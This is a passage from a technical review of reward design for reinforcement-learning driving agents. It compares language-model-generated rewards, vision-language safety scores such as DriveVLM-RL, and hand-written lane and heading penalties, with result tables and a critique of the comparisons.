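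*Pictura* (2026), a later simulator modelled on Gigaflow, places goals along the lanes, so the cars have to follow the road network to reach them. Lane rules matter more when other road users are human. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play alone can produce driving conventions that work among the agents but not with people.

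### Language models that write the reward

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, let several copies of GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images, design both the reward and the sequence of training tasks. Training has five stages of 1,000 drives. At each stage:

1. One copy sets the aim, such as basic driving skills on an empty road.
2. Others suggest reward terms and suitable values, and choose how difficult the traffic should be.
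3. Two more turn these suggestions into reward code and a list of tasks. The system does this five times in parallel.
4. The agent trains under each of the five versions and then takes a test.
5. Another copy compares the results, including scores for video clips, and picks the version to continue from.

Lane keeping reappeared at the first stage of the published example, where GPT-4o recommended it as a basic skill. The code takes a yes-or-no lane-keeping value as an input, but not heading or offset in metres. The agent hardly needs either, because it only chooses a speed, lane changes and waypoints from the road map. Each waypoint already includes a position and a heading, and a conventional controller does the steering.

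The researchers tested each agent in 100 drives on a multi-lane road where it had to overtake slower cars.

| Method | Success in dense traffic |
|---|---|
| Expert's reward | 62% |
| Expert's reward and expert's task sequence | 77% |
| AutoReward, an earlier generator, first attempt | 48% |
| AutoReward after five revisions | 70% |
| Peng and colleagues' system | 93% |

AutoReward's first reward did worse than the expert's, so revision mattered more than the initial draft. The full system's 31-point lead over the expert's reward overstates the value of generated rewards, because it also reflects the task sequence and the repeated choice of the best of five versions. A fairer comparison would have let the expert revise the reward four times, with five attempts at each stage.

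### Scoring scenes in words

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models, which relate images to text, to estimate how dangerous a scene is. The models run only during training, so the finished agent drives without them.

CLIP measures how closely an image matches a sentence. It compares a view from above with "The road is clear with no car accidents" and with a sentence about two cars colliding. If the front camera shows a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or animal, a second model, Qwen3-VL, writes a description of the danger, and CLIP compares the camera image with it. The program adds the results and converts the total to a safety score S from 0 to 1.

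The safety score sets the desired speed, as a share of the maximum. The rest of the reward looks familiar:

R = speed factor × centring factor × heading factor × stability factor

The speed factor measures how close the car is to the desired speed, and the stability factor penalises swaying from side to side. The researchers multiply the factors for the same reason as Vergara and, like Vergara, end a drive at 3 m from the lane centre.

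When S is 0, the desired speed is also 0, so the formula gives the maximum reward to a car standing straight in the middle of its lane. That is right while a pedestrian crosses, but S must rise again afterwards for the formula to reward driving on. The desired speed is also sensitive to small changes in the total from CLIP. With the paper's example limits of −0.1 and 0.2, a change of 0.03 in that total shifts the desired speed by a tenth of its maximum.

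Huang and colleagues trained all their agents in one CARLA town and tested them on ten routes there, with three training runs per method.

| Reward | Success | Collision speed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 0% | 0.3 km/h |
| Hand-tuned sum, including lane centring | 50% | 16.0 km/h |
| Hand-written smoothness reward | 40% | 6.1 km/h |
| LORD, which scores images against descriptions of danger | 0% | 1.5 km/h |
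| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 1.8 km/h |

Over three runs on each of ten routes, the new agent succeeded in 17 of 30 drives, against 15 for the hand-tuned sum. Its lower collision speed is more promising. It had the lowest collision speed in each of four other towns, but across those towns it reached its destination in only 5.8 per cent of drives, compared with 14.3 per cent for the smoothness reward.

LORD and three other rewards based on image similarity produced agents that averaged less than 0.4 km/h. The researchers trained one agent with their own safety score but without the product of driving factors. Its success rate was 40 per cent, and its collision speed rose to 9.5 km/h. They say this agent could score well by standing almost still, but it averaged 14.0 km/h, close to the full system's 14.5. The result suggests that the driving factors help, though it comes from a single run and doesn't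 separate lane centring from speed control.

### The case for hand-written penalties

Most of these systems keep some form of lane term, and all of them leave important choices to people.

| System | Lane and heading terms | Still set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| *Balancing Progress and Safety* | Offset, at a low weight | Levels, ratio between them, clearances, end rewards |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Lane keeping, third of five goals | Order, tolerance, reward terms |
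| *CaRL* | No reward for position or heading | Penalty factors, rules for ending a drive |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Both | Terms, range of weights, final setting |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes-or-no lane keeping | Inputs available to the code, set of possible tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Both, as factors in a product | Fixed sentences, score limits, driving factors |

A hand-written penalty takes almost no computation. Qwen3-VL ran on its own graphics processor and labelled about one scene per second, so Huang and colleagues had to let the agent keep driving and add the rewards later.

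A formula is also easy to check. Before training anything, a designer can calculate the reward for a car facing backwards, an unwrapped angle or a swerve of 2.1 m. Most of Knox and colleagues' eight checks can also be done before training. Nobody can check a vision-language score as completely, because it depends on every detail of the image. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL describe every frame, success fell to 30 per cent. They blame delays and false warnings, such as a warning that a vehicle might suddenly appear on a clear road. The smallest object detector they tried also mistook a fire hydrant for a pedestrian.

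A fault in a hand-designed reward can often be corrected in one line, for example by wrapping an angle, taking an absolute value or setting a minimum for a factor. Retraining the agent takes longer, but it is also necessary after correcting a generated reward. If the fault lies in a language model's judgement, the designer also has to find a new prompt or model and check that it hasn't introduced other errors.

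A formula shows exactly how large the penalty is for half a metre of offset, but not whether an agent trained on it will learn to drive well. Its transparency is therefore a better defence of the individual penalties than of the weights between them. Abouelazm and colleagues kept their hand-written terms and changed only how the agent used them, and success in dense traffic rose from 43 to 64 per cent. A designer with a fixed learning algorithm, or too little computing power for such methods, can still do much of the reward design by using a simple sum, testing a few cases on paper and changing the numbers as needed.
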